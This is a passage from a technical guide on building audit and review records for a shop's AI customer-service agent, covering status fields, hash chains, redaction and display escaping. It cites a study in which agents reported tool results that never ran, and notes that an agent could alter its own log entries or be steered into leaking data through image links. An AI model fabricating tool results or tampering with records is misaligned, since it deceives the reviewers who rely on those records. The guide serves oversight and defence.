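`on_behalf_of` identifies the customer and the message that led to the call. If another agent had passed the complaint on, `delegated_by` would contain that agent's name. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that may run from the user through the agent and an add-on skill to the tool and an outside service. Their system, Aegis, records the session and the component that made the call, but only part of the chain behind them, so developers may have to build a field for the rest themselves.

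The `flag` group records why the call ran and why it is in the queue. The policy version identifies the rules in force on 5 October, which the employee has to use to judge this refund even if the shop raises its limit to 100 euros next month. `approval_id` is empty because nobody approved the call beforehand. For approved calls, the format that Shah and Kathrotia propose also records how many times the agent has used the approval, which would reveal a second refund made under an approval meant for one.

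The `undo` group contains the operation that would restore the earlier state, the reference that operation needs and the deadline for using it. In this example, the payment service accepts cancellations until 15:00 and then passes the day's refunds to the banks. The employee who arrives at 16:30 is too late to cancel and would have to ask the customer to return the money. For a sent email, the whole group would be `null`.

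The last group of fields covers the review. `assigned_to` names the team responsible for the verdict. If no team is assigned, the entry is only a log line. `verdict` holds a short code such as `wrong_amount`, `wrong_order` or `not_eligible`, because a developer can't tell what to fix from a bare rejection. The note is for anything the codes don't cover.

### Execution status and review status

The execution status can change in these ways:

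```
started ──┬──> succeeded <──┐
          ├──> unknown ─────┤
          └──> failed <─────┘
```

A record's status changes from "unknown" when a check or a person establishes what happened. "Succeeded" and "failed" are final. If the shop had cancelled the refund at 14:40, the record's status would still be "succeeded", because the payment service did issue the refund. The cancellation would be a separate call with its own record.

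The review status follows a different path:

```
pending ──> in review ──┬──> accepted
   ^          │   ^     ├──> rejected
   └──────────┘   │     └──> escalated ──┐
                  └──────────────────────┘
```

The arrow back to "pending" is for when an employee opens a record and then has to leave it. An "escalated" record needs a verdict from somebody else, and it returns to "in review" when that person opens it. A manager can also reopen an accepted or rejected record, which sets it back to "pending".

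A failed call shows why one field can't do both jobs. Suppose the agent mixes up two digits and requests a 40-euro refund on order 8821. The shop has already refunded that order in full, so the payment service rejects the request.

| Time | Event | Execution status | Review status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The wrapper saves the record and calls the tool | started | pending |
| 14:02:01 | The payment service refuses the refund | failed | pending |
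| 16:30 | The employee opens the record | failed | in review |
| 16:32 | The employee notices that the customer wrote "8812" and rejects the call | failed | rejected |

With a single status field, the wrapper would have to choose between "failed" and "pending" at 14:02:01. If it wrote "failed", the call would disappear from a queue of pending items, and nobody would learn that the agent confuses order numbers. If it left "pending", the employee couldn't tell that no money had moved. No money was lost this time, but the next mixed-up number may belong to an order that the service will refund.

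The two statuses can also reach their final values in either order. If a refund call times out, the employee may decide that the customer deserved the money and accept the call while its execution status is still "unknown". Somebody still has to find out whether the customer received the money, so the list of unsettled payments should depend only on the execution status.

### Adding verdicts instead of replacing them

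Suppose the employee accepts the refund on order 8812 on Monday. On Wednesday a manager finds that the customer had sent the same photo of a cracked lamp with an earlier complaint.

| No. | Time | Person | New review status | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 16:30 | employee_07 | in review | |
| 2 | Monday 16:31 | employee_07 | accepted | Photo shows the crack |
| 3 | Wednesday 10:15 | manager_02 | pending | Same photo in an older complaint |
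| 4 | Wednesday 10:16 | manager_02 | in review | |
| 5 | Wednesday 10:40 | manager_02 | rejected | Not eligible |

If each change overwrote the last, the record would end up with one verdict, a rejection by `manager_02`. Nobody could see that an employee had looked at the refund the same day and found nothing wrong. The review lag would appear to be almost 45 hours, although the first verdict came after two and a half hours. The shop also couldn't count how often a first reviewer accepts something that a colleague later rejects, which is one of the few ways to measure its reviewers.

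It is therefore better to keep review events in a separate table and only ever add rows:

```python
db.execute("""CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS review_events
              (record_id TEXT, number INTEGER, at TEXT, person TEXT,
               status TEXT, verdict TEXT, note TEXT,
               PRIMARY KEY (record_id, number))""")
```

The latest row holds the current review status, and software can use it to fill in the `review` group of the JSON record. If two employees decide at the same moment, both try to add event 2. Because of the primary key, the database accepts only the first attempt, and the other employee's screen reloads with the colleague's verdict.

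The same reasoning applies to the execution status. The `UPDATE` statement in the previous section's code replaces "started" with "succeeded". An organization that wants to use its records as evidence would add a second entry for the outcome and leave the first unchanged.

### What a missing field costs

A long list of fields invites cuts, and some cuts are harmless. To find out which, Nian and colleagues propose asking what a later audit has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They attach measures to each question. Two of them concern the record of individual actions:

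- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one field on record ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = the average, over the actions on record, of (necessary fields on record ÷ necessary fields)

The "necessary" fields are the smallest set that lets someone reconstruct an action's effect. Suppose a conversation contains four relevant actions: a lookup, a refund, an email, and a deletion by a script that bypassed the wrapper. The first three have records, so coverage is 3/4. Suppose also that the necessary fields are tool, parameters, result and time. The refund's record has all four, the lookup's lacks the result, and the email's lacks the result and the message text, which belongs in the parameters. Fidelity is (1 + 3/4 + 2/4) ÷ 3, which is also 3/4. A log that recorded every relevant action but only by tool name would have perfect coverage and low fidelity.

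The shop can easily test fidelity on a handful of records. Coverage is harder to test because the shop has to find actions that are missing from its own log. It can do this by comparing the log with the payment company's list of refunds.

The paper measures the share of a run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear in the record, and the size of what is missing. A run with ten phases, one of them missing, has a share of 0.9 whether the missing phase had one step or a thousand.

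The part most useful for designing a record concerns policies. The paper covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which it calls structural policies. Applying such a policy to a record gives "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means that the record doesn't permit an answer. The paper proves that the outcome is ⊥ if any field the policy needs is missing from all the records that could supply it.

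An auditor needs every field in F to decide the policy, but has only the fields that appear in the records of S. The field f is in F but in none of these records, so the auditor can't decide the policy. The shop can't fix this by collecting more entries of the same kind, because they would also lack f.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it depends heavily on the word "needs". Take the rule "at most 50 euros, and only within 30 days of delivery". A refund of 70 euros plainly breaks it, even if nobody knows the delivery date, but the proposition would count it as undecidable because one required field is missing. A shop can avoid the problem by writing each condition as a separate rule. Four such rules, applied to the six-column table and to the full record, give the following result:

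| Rule | Fields it needs | Six columns | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund over 50 euros without approval | Amount, approval | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Time of refund, delivery date on file | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Refund only to the customer who placed the order | Customer in the chat, customer on the order | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Refunds only in euros | Currency | Decidable | Decidable |

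The paper calls the share of decidable rules the structural policy decidability rate. Here it is 1/4 for the six columns and 4/4 for the full record. (The first rule is undecidable for the six columns in the paper's strict sense. For a refund of 40 euros, a person would see at once that no approval was necessary.)

The shop can therefore write down its rules first, list the fields each rule needs, and only then decide what to leave out. Many rules, however, will depend on judgement rather than fields. A reviewer can't check a rule like "Be generous to regular customers", however complete the record is, and the paper leaves such rules as an open problem. It also sets no thresholds for adequate coverage or fidelity, and nobody has yet used the full set of measures to audit a running system from start to finish.

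### The delivery date that changed

The 30-day rule shows why `facts_on_file` is in the record. At 14:01:52 the agent calls `look_up_order`, and the shop's database gives the delivery date of order 8812 as 8 September. The refund on 5 October comes 27 days later, within the limit. At 15:10 the courier corrects the delivery date to 2 September, when a neighbour accepted the parcel, and the shop's database now has that date. When the employee opens the order at 16:30, the refund appears to have gone out 33 days after delivery, three days too late.

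If nobody saved the date that the agent received, the employee can establish that the refund went out too late according to the corrected date, but not whether the agent broke the rule. The agent may have received 8 September and acted correctly, it may have ignored a correction that arrived before 14:01, or it may never have checked the date. In the proposition's terms, F contains the time of the refund and the delivery date on file at that time. Neither the lookup's record nor the refund's record contains that delivery date, so the outcome is ⊥.

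The shop's next step depends on the answer. In the first case, the agent needs no change, and the shop may want to talk to the courier. In the other cases, the agent will keep paying late refunds until somebody fixes it. An employee who looks only at the current database would reject the call and ask a developer to look for a fault that may not exist.

If the review record doesn't include the date, the employee can't recover it from the record later. They can look in the shop's order database if it keeps a history of its changes, but then the review depends on a second system being complete and available. It is simpler for the wrapper to copy the date when the refund runs. For each tool, a developer lists the facts that the rules need. The wrapper takes them from the session's latest lookup of the same order and stores them with the lookup's record ID and the time. If there was no lookup,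 the wrapper writes `null`, so the employee can see that the agent issued the refund without looking up the order.

### Why the wrapper supplies the facts

Ordinary code writes the record because a model may misreport what it did. Experiments show that agents sometimes report things that never happened.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs in which 13 agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of the tools always returned the same result for the same parameters, so software could recompute what the agent should have found. A program then checked, without using a language model, whether the agent had called the right tools, whether the calls ran with the right parameters, whether they left the right changes behind, and whether the values in the final answer matched what the tools had returned.

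One part of the study counted runs in which the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The share ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. These shares are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the runs that a language-model judge flagged.

The software around the models caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 relevant runs with proprietary models, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs in this set-up and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format for tool calls. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the shop's agent, and all the models are older than today's. A loop that always runs the requested tools before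 it accepts a final answer would avoid this particular fault. In a small pilot with four OpenAI models, invented results were about as common with real tools (11.6% of runs) as with simulated ones (13.8%), so the simulation probably did not cause them.

If the agent tells a customer that a 40-euro refund is on the way but the refund tool never ran, there is no record to review. To find such cases, the shop can save the agent's closing message and queue the conversation for review if the message mentions a refund but no refund in the session's records has the status "succeeded".

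In the study's second experiment, Gurram intercepted the first tool call of a run and replaced one parameter value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, but Gurram treats this subset as descriptive because the altered run determines which pairs belong to it.

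The agents rarely noticed the fault. In 157 of the 286 pairs where a correct answer became a wrong one, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 152 of these 157, the model had requested the correct parameters, so a log of requests alone would have shown nothing wrong. Gurram could find the fault because the logs held both the requested and the executed parameters. The shop's record has a field for each for the same reason.

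People who saw only the agents' answers also misjudged some runs. Three annotators, who had a description of each task but not the tools' true results, labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect and agreed closely with one another. The program disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

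In a separate comparison, the program checked 1,040 runs twice, first using only the answers and then using the calls behind them as well. It passed 49.4% of the runs on the answers alone and 41.5% when the calls were included. The difference comes from answers that looked right but failed once the check included how the agent had reached them.

The record should also include the agent's explanation, because an employee may want to know the agent's reason for a refund. The explanation should have its own field, with a name that marks it as a claim. The amount, the date and the result should come from the wrapper.

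### Matching the fields to OpenTelemetry

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to collect technical data about their software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation, and spans from the same request share a trace ID. The standard has a span for tool calls, `execute_tool`, so a company may be able to fill part of its review record from data it already has.

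The standard is still changing. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, where as of 21 August they had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The notice at the old address, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, marks that page as no longer maintained. The attribute names below come from the registry, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which labels them as moved. The requirement levels come from an edition at the old address, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, so developers should check them against the new repository.

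| Review record | OpenTelemetry | Level for `execute_tool` |
|---|---|---|
| `tool.name` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| `tool_call_id` | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available |
| `params_executed` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| `result` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| `error` | `error.type` | Required if the call ended in an error |
| `trace_id`, `started_at`, `finished_at` | Trace ID, start and end of the span | Part of every span |
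| `session_id` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Not listed for this span |
| `agent.version` | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Not listed for this span |
| `agent.model` | `gen_ai.response.model` | Belongs to the model's span |
| `params_requested` | Tool call inside `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in, on the model's span |
| `tool.version`, `facts_on_file`, `flag`, `undo` | No counterpart | |

Since version 1.41 of the conventions, the span's name must also include the tool's name (Greptime, 2026). A refund would appear as `execute_tool issue_refund`.

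A reviewer most needs the two opt-in rows for the tool call. OpenTelemetry leaves them out unless a developer turns them on, because they may contain sensitive information. A standard installation would record that `issue_refund` ran and how long it took, but not the order number or the amount. In the terms used above, it would have high coverage but low fidelity.

The standard also has no predefined way to record that a call's outcome is unknown. A refund that times out can have the error type `timeout`, but this doesn't show whether the refund never happened or its confirmation got lost. The `result` attribute is only for successful calls, so the reason for a refusal has to go elsewhere.

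The conventions include evaluation attributes for a label, such as "pass" or "fail", and a free-text explanation, which could hold the employee's verdict and note. But these attributes are meant for scoring a model's response, and they have no place for the reviewer's name or for a review that is still open.

It is best to keep the review record in its own database and copy the suitable fields to OpenTelemetry. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans, which is fine for measuring speed but would drop refunds from the review queue. For large or sensitive content in production, OpenTelemetry recommends external storage with a reference on the span. It has not yet defined a common form for these references, so the shop needs its own attribute for the `record_id`. Using separate field names in the database also protects the shop from changes in the standard. For example, version 1.37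 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and libraries that use the older names should keep them by default until a developer opts in to the new ones. Two libraries in the same shop may therefore use different names for the same thing.

### Detecting changes to the record

The employee's verdict is only as good as the record, and somebody may have an interest in changing it. A developer could hide a fault, or an agent with access to the database could alter its own entries. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

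| Level | Protection | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | `review.db`, where anyone with access can change a row |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | A storage service that refuses changes |
| 2 | Hash chain: a change to one entry invalidates those after it | Entries with a hash that covers the previous hash |
| 3 | Digital signature: outsiders can verify the entries | The same chain with a signature on each hash |

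A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can find two texts that give the same one. A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and || means that one text follows directly on the other.

A reader can follow this by hand with a toy function H, which treats its input as a number and returns the remainder after division by 97. Each entry has only four digits, two for the amount in euros and two for the event (01 for started, 02 for succeeded, 03 for accepted). The chain begins with h_0 = 00.

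| Entry | Content | Input to H | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 = 4001 | Refund of 40 euros started | 004001 | h_1 = 24 |
| r_2 = 4002 | Refund of 40 euros succeeded | 244002 | h_2 = 47 |
| r_3 = 4003 | Employee accepted 40 euros | 474003 | h_3 = 61 |

Now suppose somebody changes the second entry from 40 euros to 14, the amount the shop really owed. The input becomes 241402 and the hash 66, which doesn't match the stored 47. If the forger replaces the stored hash with 66 too, the third entry's input becomes 664003 and its hash 38 instead of the stored 61. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the second entry to the end of the chain.

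With only 97 possible values, the toy function would miss about one change in a hundred. A real chain uses a function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible values:

```python
import hashlib, json

def chain_hash(previous, entry):
    text = json.dumps(entry, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256((previous + text).encode()).hexdigest()
```

`sort_keys` puts the fields in a fixed order, because reordering them would change the entry's hash. Editing an old entry breaks the chain even when the edit is legitimate, which is another reason to add events instead of overwriting entries. Redaction is one such edit, so the shop has to plan for it before starting the chain.

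Someone who controls the database can easily recalculate the whole chain, and Shah and Kathrotia's design explicitly doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without r_3. The shop can detect both kinds of tampering if it regularly stores the latest hash elsewhere, for instance in a nightly email to its accountant. Anyone who later changes an entry from before that email can't reproduce the hash in it. The order of the levels is therefore a little misleading. A chain in an ordinary database reveals some changes but prevents none, whereas the append-only storage of level 1 prevents deletion, so a careful shop would use both.

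A signature adds proof of origin. The wrapper signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature without trusting the shop's database. Since h_3 depends on all the earlier entries, one signature on it covers all three. The private key must be out of reach of the agent and of the people whose work the records concern, or they could sign a forged chain. Aegis reaches level 3 by combining signatures with a SHA-256 chain, and the short delays reported earlier came from the same set-up. Signing old records later helps less because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature can't rule out changes made before it.

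Even a signed chain doesn't prove that the wrapper recorded every call or that each entry was true when written. If a script bypasses the wrapper, the chain has no entry for what it did, and every hash still matches. If a bug in the wrapper saves 14 euros when the payment service paid 40, the chain preserves the wrong amount. Both faults can be found only by comparing the record with outside evidence, such as in the nightly check against the payment company's list, where `rf_3051` would appear with 40 euros.

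## What to remove or neutralise before a reviewer sees the record

Most of the text in the shop's review records comes from other sources. The model supplies the `reason`, the customer supplies the message and the payment service supplies the `result`. Any of these can contain a password or phone number that the employee doesn't need to see, or code that the employee's browser would run.

Developers often call the treatment of both problems "sanitising". OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, uses the word for protection against forged log entries and adds in brackets that the same step can remove sensitive data. The two jobs are easier to get right separately:

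- Redaction removes or replaces secret and personal values. It protects them from the reviewer and from anyone else who can read the stored records.
- Escaping encodes text so that the reviewer's screen shows it instead of acting on it. It protects the reviewer from text that outsiders or the model wrote.

Escaping a password leaves it readable, and a message can still contain a script after redaction removes every name and number. Redaction may also remove information the employee needs to reach a verdict, while escaping keeps all of it.

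### Where to redact

MITRE's *CWE-532*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that logs often give attackers an additional, less protected path to sensitive data. A review queue can easily become such a path because it exists to let people read what the agent did. The shop can redact at three points.

| | Before writing | At display | Encrypted original with a redacted display copy |
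|---|---|---|---|
| Where the value remains | Nowhere in the records | In the database, backups and exports | In the database, unreadable without the key |
| If a rule removes too much | The evidence is gone | A developer corrects the rule and the value reappears | The same |
| Main cost | Lost evidence | Anyone with database access can read everything | Keys to manage and two copies to delete |

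The wrapper should remove credentials such as passwords and access keys before it writes the record, because no reviewer needs them to judge a refund. It may still need some personal data. If `send_email` times out, for example, the wrapper may need the recipient's address to retry the call. It can store the parameters in encrypted form and show the reviewer a copy without the address.

The SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar division in its coding rules. Some information may be logged where only certain administrators can read it, credit card numbers may be logged only if encrypted, and passwords shouldn't be logged at all.

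The wrapper can generate the display copy each time someone opens the record, so that a corrected rule also applies to old records. But then nobody can tell later what the employee saw when accepting the refund, unless the wrapper saves the version number of the display rules with each verdict.

Encryption also lets the shop erase personal data without editing old entries, which would break the hash chain. The shop can encrypt each record's personal data with a separate key and compute the chain over the encrypted text. To erase the data, it destroys the key and every backup of it. The encrypted text remains, so the shop should check with its data protection adviser that this counts as erasure.

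### Secrets that arrive by accident

Two lines in the wrapper's code could accidentally save a secret. `json.dumps(result, default=str)` turns any object that JSON can't serialise into text, whatever it contains. `f"Outcome unknown: {error}"` copies the payment library's error message into the record and also sends it to the model.

Reyes (2024), in *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, calls objects of this kind "kitchen sinks". One of the talk's examples is an error object that includes the library's configuration and the full response, both containing secrets. In a similar example from MITRE, an error message exposes the database query that failed. The wrapper can avoid this by saving a short code of its own, such as `timeout`, and passing only that code to the model.

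A further precaution is to wrap credentials in an object that prints as "[redacted]":

```python
class Secret:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value
    def __str__(self):
        return "[redacted]"
    __repr__ = __str__
    def unwrap(self):
        return self._value
```

If the payment key reaches `json.dumps` in this form, `default=str` writes "[redacted]". Code that needs the real key has to call `unwrap()`, which is easy to search for. Reyes recommends the same design, with examples in TypeScript. In Python, the class must not inherit from `str`, because `json.dumps` would then write the real value.

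People also enter secrets where no one asked for them. Reyes notes that users type passwords into the username field, and customers may well paste a card number into a support chat. Ordinary text can contain secrets too. An employee who opens the record of a password-reset email before the customer has used the link could use it to take over the account.

The text may also end up outside the review database. Reyes describes an error-monitoring service that received a database password because it collected local variables after a crash. OpenTelemetry data can include whole chat histories, and the standard lets recording libraries offer filters for them. The shop has to apply its redaction rules to these copies too.

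### Choosing what to show

An allowlist names the fields that the wrapper may show and treats everything else as hidden. For two of the shop's tools, it could look like this:

```python
FIELDS = {
    "issue_refund": {"order": "value", "amount": "value",
                     "currency": "value", "reason": "text"},
    "send_email":   {"to": "tag", "subject": "text", "body": "text"},
}
```

The wrapper shows a "value" field if it has the expected format, for example a number with two decimals for the amount. Otherwise, it treats the field as free text, which is scanned for secrets. For a "tag" field, the employee sees a code in place of the value, as explained below.

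The alternative is a blocklist of forbidden names such as `password`. If the payment company adds a field called `payer_iban` to its responses next month, a blocklist lets the bank account number through until someone notices. An allowlist hides it and shows the employee that an unfamiliar field exists. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns against accidentally logging sensitive information as part of a compound object.

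An allowlist can't filter free text, because it allows the `reason` field through whatever the field contains. Pattern scans search for values with a recognisable form, such as an access key with a fixed prefix and length, which is easy to find. Card numbers are harder to identify because a parcel number can have the same number of digits. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others. Testing it rules out nine in ten random numbers, but some parcel numbers pass the test by chance and are removed from the display copy.

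A scan won't recognise a password that is an ordinary word, and it can miss a secret inside another format. Reyes shows a log in which an email service's response repeats the original request, including a login link, as JSON within a string. The wrapper should decode such strings and apply the field rules to their contents. Because scans can miss secrets, they work best as a second layer behind the allowlist. Reyes suggests making them stricter in testing, where the software can stop with an error instead of quietly removing a secret it finds.

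Scans can also be too slow. A badly written pattern may take minutes on certain long texts, and if it runs while the wrapper saves the result, the refund's record stays at "started". The shop can reject very long chat messages and use a pattern library whose running time grows only in proportion to the text's length. Reyes found that a redaction step in an application's logging code took less than 1% of running time.

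### Matching values without showing them

Sometimes an employee doesn't need to see a phone number but does need to know whether it matches the one in another record. A hash function seems to allow this, since equal inputs give equal outputs and nobody can reverse the calculation.

However, an attacker can recover a customer's phone number without reversing its hash, by hashing every possible number until one matches. A Berlin number with eight digits after the area code has 10^8 possible values, so a program that hashes a million per second can try them all in 100 seconds. A longer hash doesn't help, because the attacker is guessing the input. Adding a fixed piece of text before hashing doesn't help either if the attacker can find that text in the code.

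A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation. The standard construction is HMAC, and the tag for a value v is

tag = HMAC(k, v)

where k is a long random key. An attacker who has the tags but not the key can't check any guesses. In Python:

```python
import hmac

def tag(kind, value, key):
    text = f"{kind}:{value}".encode()
    code = hmac.new(key, text, "sha256").hexdigest()
    return f"[{kind} {code[:12]}]"
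```

The function shortens the result to 12 hexadecimal digits (48 bits) so that an employee can compare two tags at a glance. 100,000 different phone numbers form about 5 × 10^9 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair shares a tag is about 5 × 10^9 ÷ 2^48, or 1 in 56,000. Eight digits would be too few, because the shop could expect about one pair with matching tags.

The value needs a uniform format before tagging, because "030 23125 014" and "+49 30 23125014" are the same number but would otherwise get different tags. The key belongs in a separate service that neither the agent nor the reviewers can use freely, since anyone who can request tags for chosen numbers can again try to guess the original by comparing tags.

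A value can also be replaced with a token, a random code that a protected table links to the original, so the shop can look the value up later. Masking leaves part of the value visible, such as the last four digits, which is why Reyes ranks it last among these methods.

### Text that acts on the reviewer's screen

Escaping has to deal with several defects, and each has its own remedy.

| Text or format | What can go wrong | Remedy |
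|---|---|---|
| HTML | The browser treats the text as part of the page and may run a script in it | Insert it as plain text |
| Line breaks | In a log with one entry per line, the second half looks like a new entry | Show the break as a visible code |
| Other control characters | A terminal may overwrite or hide earlier text | Show them as visible codes |
| Invisible characters | Two different values look the same | Show them as visible codes |
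| Direction-changing characters | The screen shows characters in a different order from the stored one | Show them as visible codes and isolate each field |
| Links | A click opens a page that an outsider controls | Show the address as text |
| Remote images | Loading the image tells its owner that somebody opened the record | Don't load it |
| Spreadsheet exports | The spreadsheet program runs a cell as a formula | Save the cell as text |

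HTML is the most serious case. The SEI describes a script in a log that sends the attacker the administrator's cookie when the administrator views the log in a browser. Such a cookie keeps a person logged in, so at the shop an outsider could use the reviewer's cookie to accept refunds in their name.

OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends inserting outside text through a browser property that never interprets it as HTML:

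```javascript
reasonField.textContent = record.reason;
```

Most modern web frameworks escape text by default but have features that switch this off, such as React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. A developer might use one to show the agent's answers with bold type and lists, but a review screen doesn't need formatting. HTML emails are an exception, because the customer saw the formatted version. The simplest solution is to make `send_email` accept only plain text.

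MITRE's *CWE-117* covers forged log entries. The attacker puts a line break in a value, followed by text that imitates the log's format. If the shop writes one line per refund to a text file, a customer could add a line about a refund that never happened, or one that blames a colleague. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, demonstrates this with a username that adds a second failed-login entry, which appears to come from the administrator. The JSON in the review database doesn't have this weakness, because `json.dumps` encodes line breaks inside a value, but the weakness can reappear when a script turns the records into a daily text summary.

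Deleting these characters would also stop the forgery, but it would hide the attempt from the employee. The developer site dipsylala therefore recommends encoding them instead. It also points out that Unicode has other line breaks, which a filter for the two traditional ones misses.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters. Persian spelling needs one, and another joins several emoji into one, but such characters can also make two different email addresses look identical. Others set the direction of text that mixes, for example, Arabic and English. One of these forces everything after it to run from right to left, so order 8812 appears on the screen as 2188. An employee might then reject a correct refund or accept a wrong one.

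Showing every such character as a code, such as `[U+200B]` for a zero-width space, works for both kinds. Persian text normally produces a few codes, so their presence alone isn't proof of an attack. Ordinary Arabic or Hebrew text can also rearrange numbers next to it on the screen. The HTML element `<bdi>` keeps the direction of one field from affecting its neighbours.

Codes don't reveal letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* includes a table of similar-looking characters and a method for using it to compare strings. The shop can use this to warn about an address that looks like the customer's but isn't.

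If the shop needs clickable links, OWASP advises allowing only addresses that begin with http or https, since some other kinds run code. Remote images are also a risk in text from the agent. Someone who can steer the model might get it to write an image address that contains a customer's data, and the reviewer's browser would send that data out when it loaded the image. A content security policy, which lists the sources a page may load from, can block outside images, but OWASP recommends it only as an additional layer of defence.

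Spreadsheets need separate treatment because text that is harmless on a web page can be a formula in a cell. Programs such as Excel treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and can do the same with a plus, a minus or an at sign. A common remedy is to put an apostrophe in front of such text. The export shouldn't add one to negative amounts, so it has to check number columns separately. Saving the record as a spreadsheet file with the cell type set to text is more reliable than using a CSV file, which has no cell types.

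### The order of the steps

The steps affect one another, so they need a fixed order:

1. Redact by field. At this point the software still knows which value is the order number and which is the phone number.
2. Scan the remaining strings for secrets. Later steps change the text, and a changed secret may no longer match its pattern.
3. Make hidden characters visible.
4. Truncate long texts. The codes from step 3 make a text longer, so a limit applied earlier wouldn't limit what appears on the screen.
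5. Encode for the screen. Truncating encoded text could cut a code such as `&lt;` in half.

Redacting before truncating is safer, although truncating first makes the scan faster. Suppose the shop's payment keys are `shopkey_` followed by 24 characters. If truncation cuts a key after 15 of the 24, the redaction pattern doesn't match what is left, and the reviewer sees more than half of the key. Reyes's example of a logging pipeline also redacts first, then truncates, then converts the entry to JSON.

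Encoding comes last because the right encoding depends on where the text ends up. The same `reason` may appear on a web page and later in a spreadsheet. OWASP advises encoding text as close as possible to when it is displayed, and warns that changing text after sanitising it can easily undo the protection. If the wrapper encoded everything for HTML before saving it, the web page would encode it again, and the employee would see `&lt;` where the customer typed `<`.

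The order leaves one gap. An invisible character in the middle of a key hides it from the scan in step 2, and step 3 then shows the employee the whole key with a code in it. The scan therefore has to look at a second version of the text without hidden characters. The following function covers steps 2 to 4 for one string:

```python
import re, unicodedata

SECRET = re.compile(r"shopkey_[A-Za-z0-9]{24}")
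LIMIT = 2000

def hidden(ch):
    return unicodedata.category(ch).startswith("C") or ch in "\u2028\u2029"

def clean(text, changes):
    text, found = SECRET.subn("[credential removed]", text)
    if found:
        changes.append(f"credentials removed: {found}")
    if SECRET.search("".join(ch for ch in text if not hidden(ch))):
        changes.append("whole text removed: disguised credential")
        return "[text removed]"
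    marked = "".join(f"[U+{ord(ch):04X}]" if hidden(ch) else ch for ch in text)
    if marked != text:
        changes.append("hidden characters shown as codes")
    if len(marked) > LIMIT:
        changes.append(f"characters cut: {len(marked) - LIMIT}")
        marked = marked[:LIMIT]
    return marked
```

The Unicode categories that begin with "C" include control characters and most invisible ones. A few invisible characters, such as variation selectors and the blank Hangul letter, are in other categories, so a complete version needs to list them separately. The screen should also let the employee open the rest of a truncated text, cleaned in the same way. Otherwise a customer could hide an important sentence by putting it after 2,000 characters of small talk.

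### The refund before and after

Suppose the customer with order 8812 had written a longer message, and the payment library had returned its own request along with the response. The relevant parts of the raw data would look like this:

```json
{
  "params_executed": {"order": "8812", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR",
                      "reason": "Lamp arrived cracked"},
  "result": {"refund_id": "rf_3051", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR",
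             "request": {"auth": "shopkey_4fT9wLq2ZrB8mKx6VnC3pYd7"}},
  "on_behalf_of": {"customer": "cust_2071",
                   "message": "My lamp from order 8812 arrived cracked.\u200b I want <b>40 euros</b> back. Call me on 030 23125 014."}
}
```

The display copy, before the browser encodes it, would be:

```json
{
  "params_executed": {"order": "8812", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR",
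                      "reason": "Lamp arrived cracked"},
  "result": {"refund_id": "rf_3051", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"customer": "cust_2071",
                   "message": "My lamp from order 8812 arrived cracked.[U+200B] I want <b>40 euros</b> back. Call me on [phone 7c1e09b2d4f6]."},
  "changes": ["result.request: field not on the list, removed before writing",
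              "message: phone number replaced by a tag",
              "message: hidden characters shown as codes"]
}
```

The wrapper removed the payment key before writing, so it isn't in the stored copy either. A second pattern in the scan found the phone number and passed it to `tag`, and the number remains in the stored copy in encrypted form. The employee sees the `<b>` as the customer typed it, because the page inserts the message as plain text. The employee can still see the order, the amount and the complaint, and can judge the refund from them.

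### When the hidden value is the one to check

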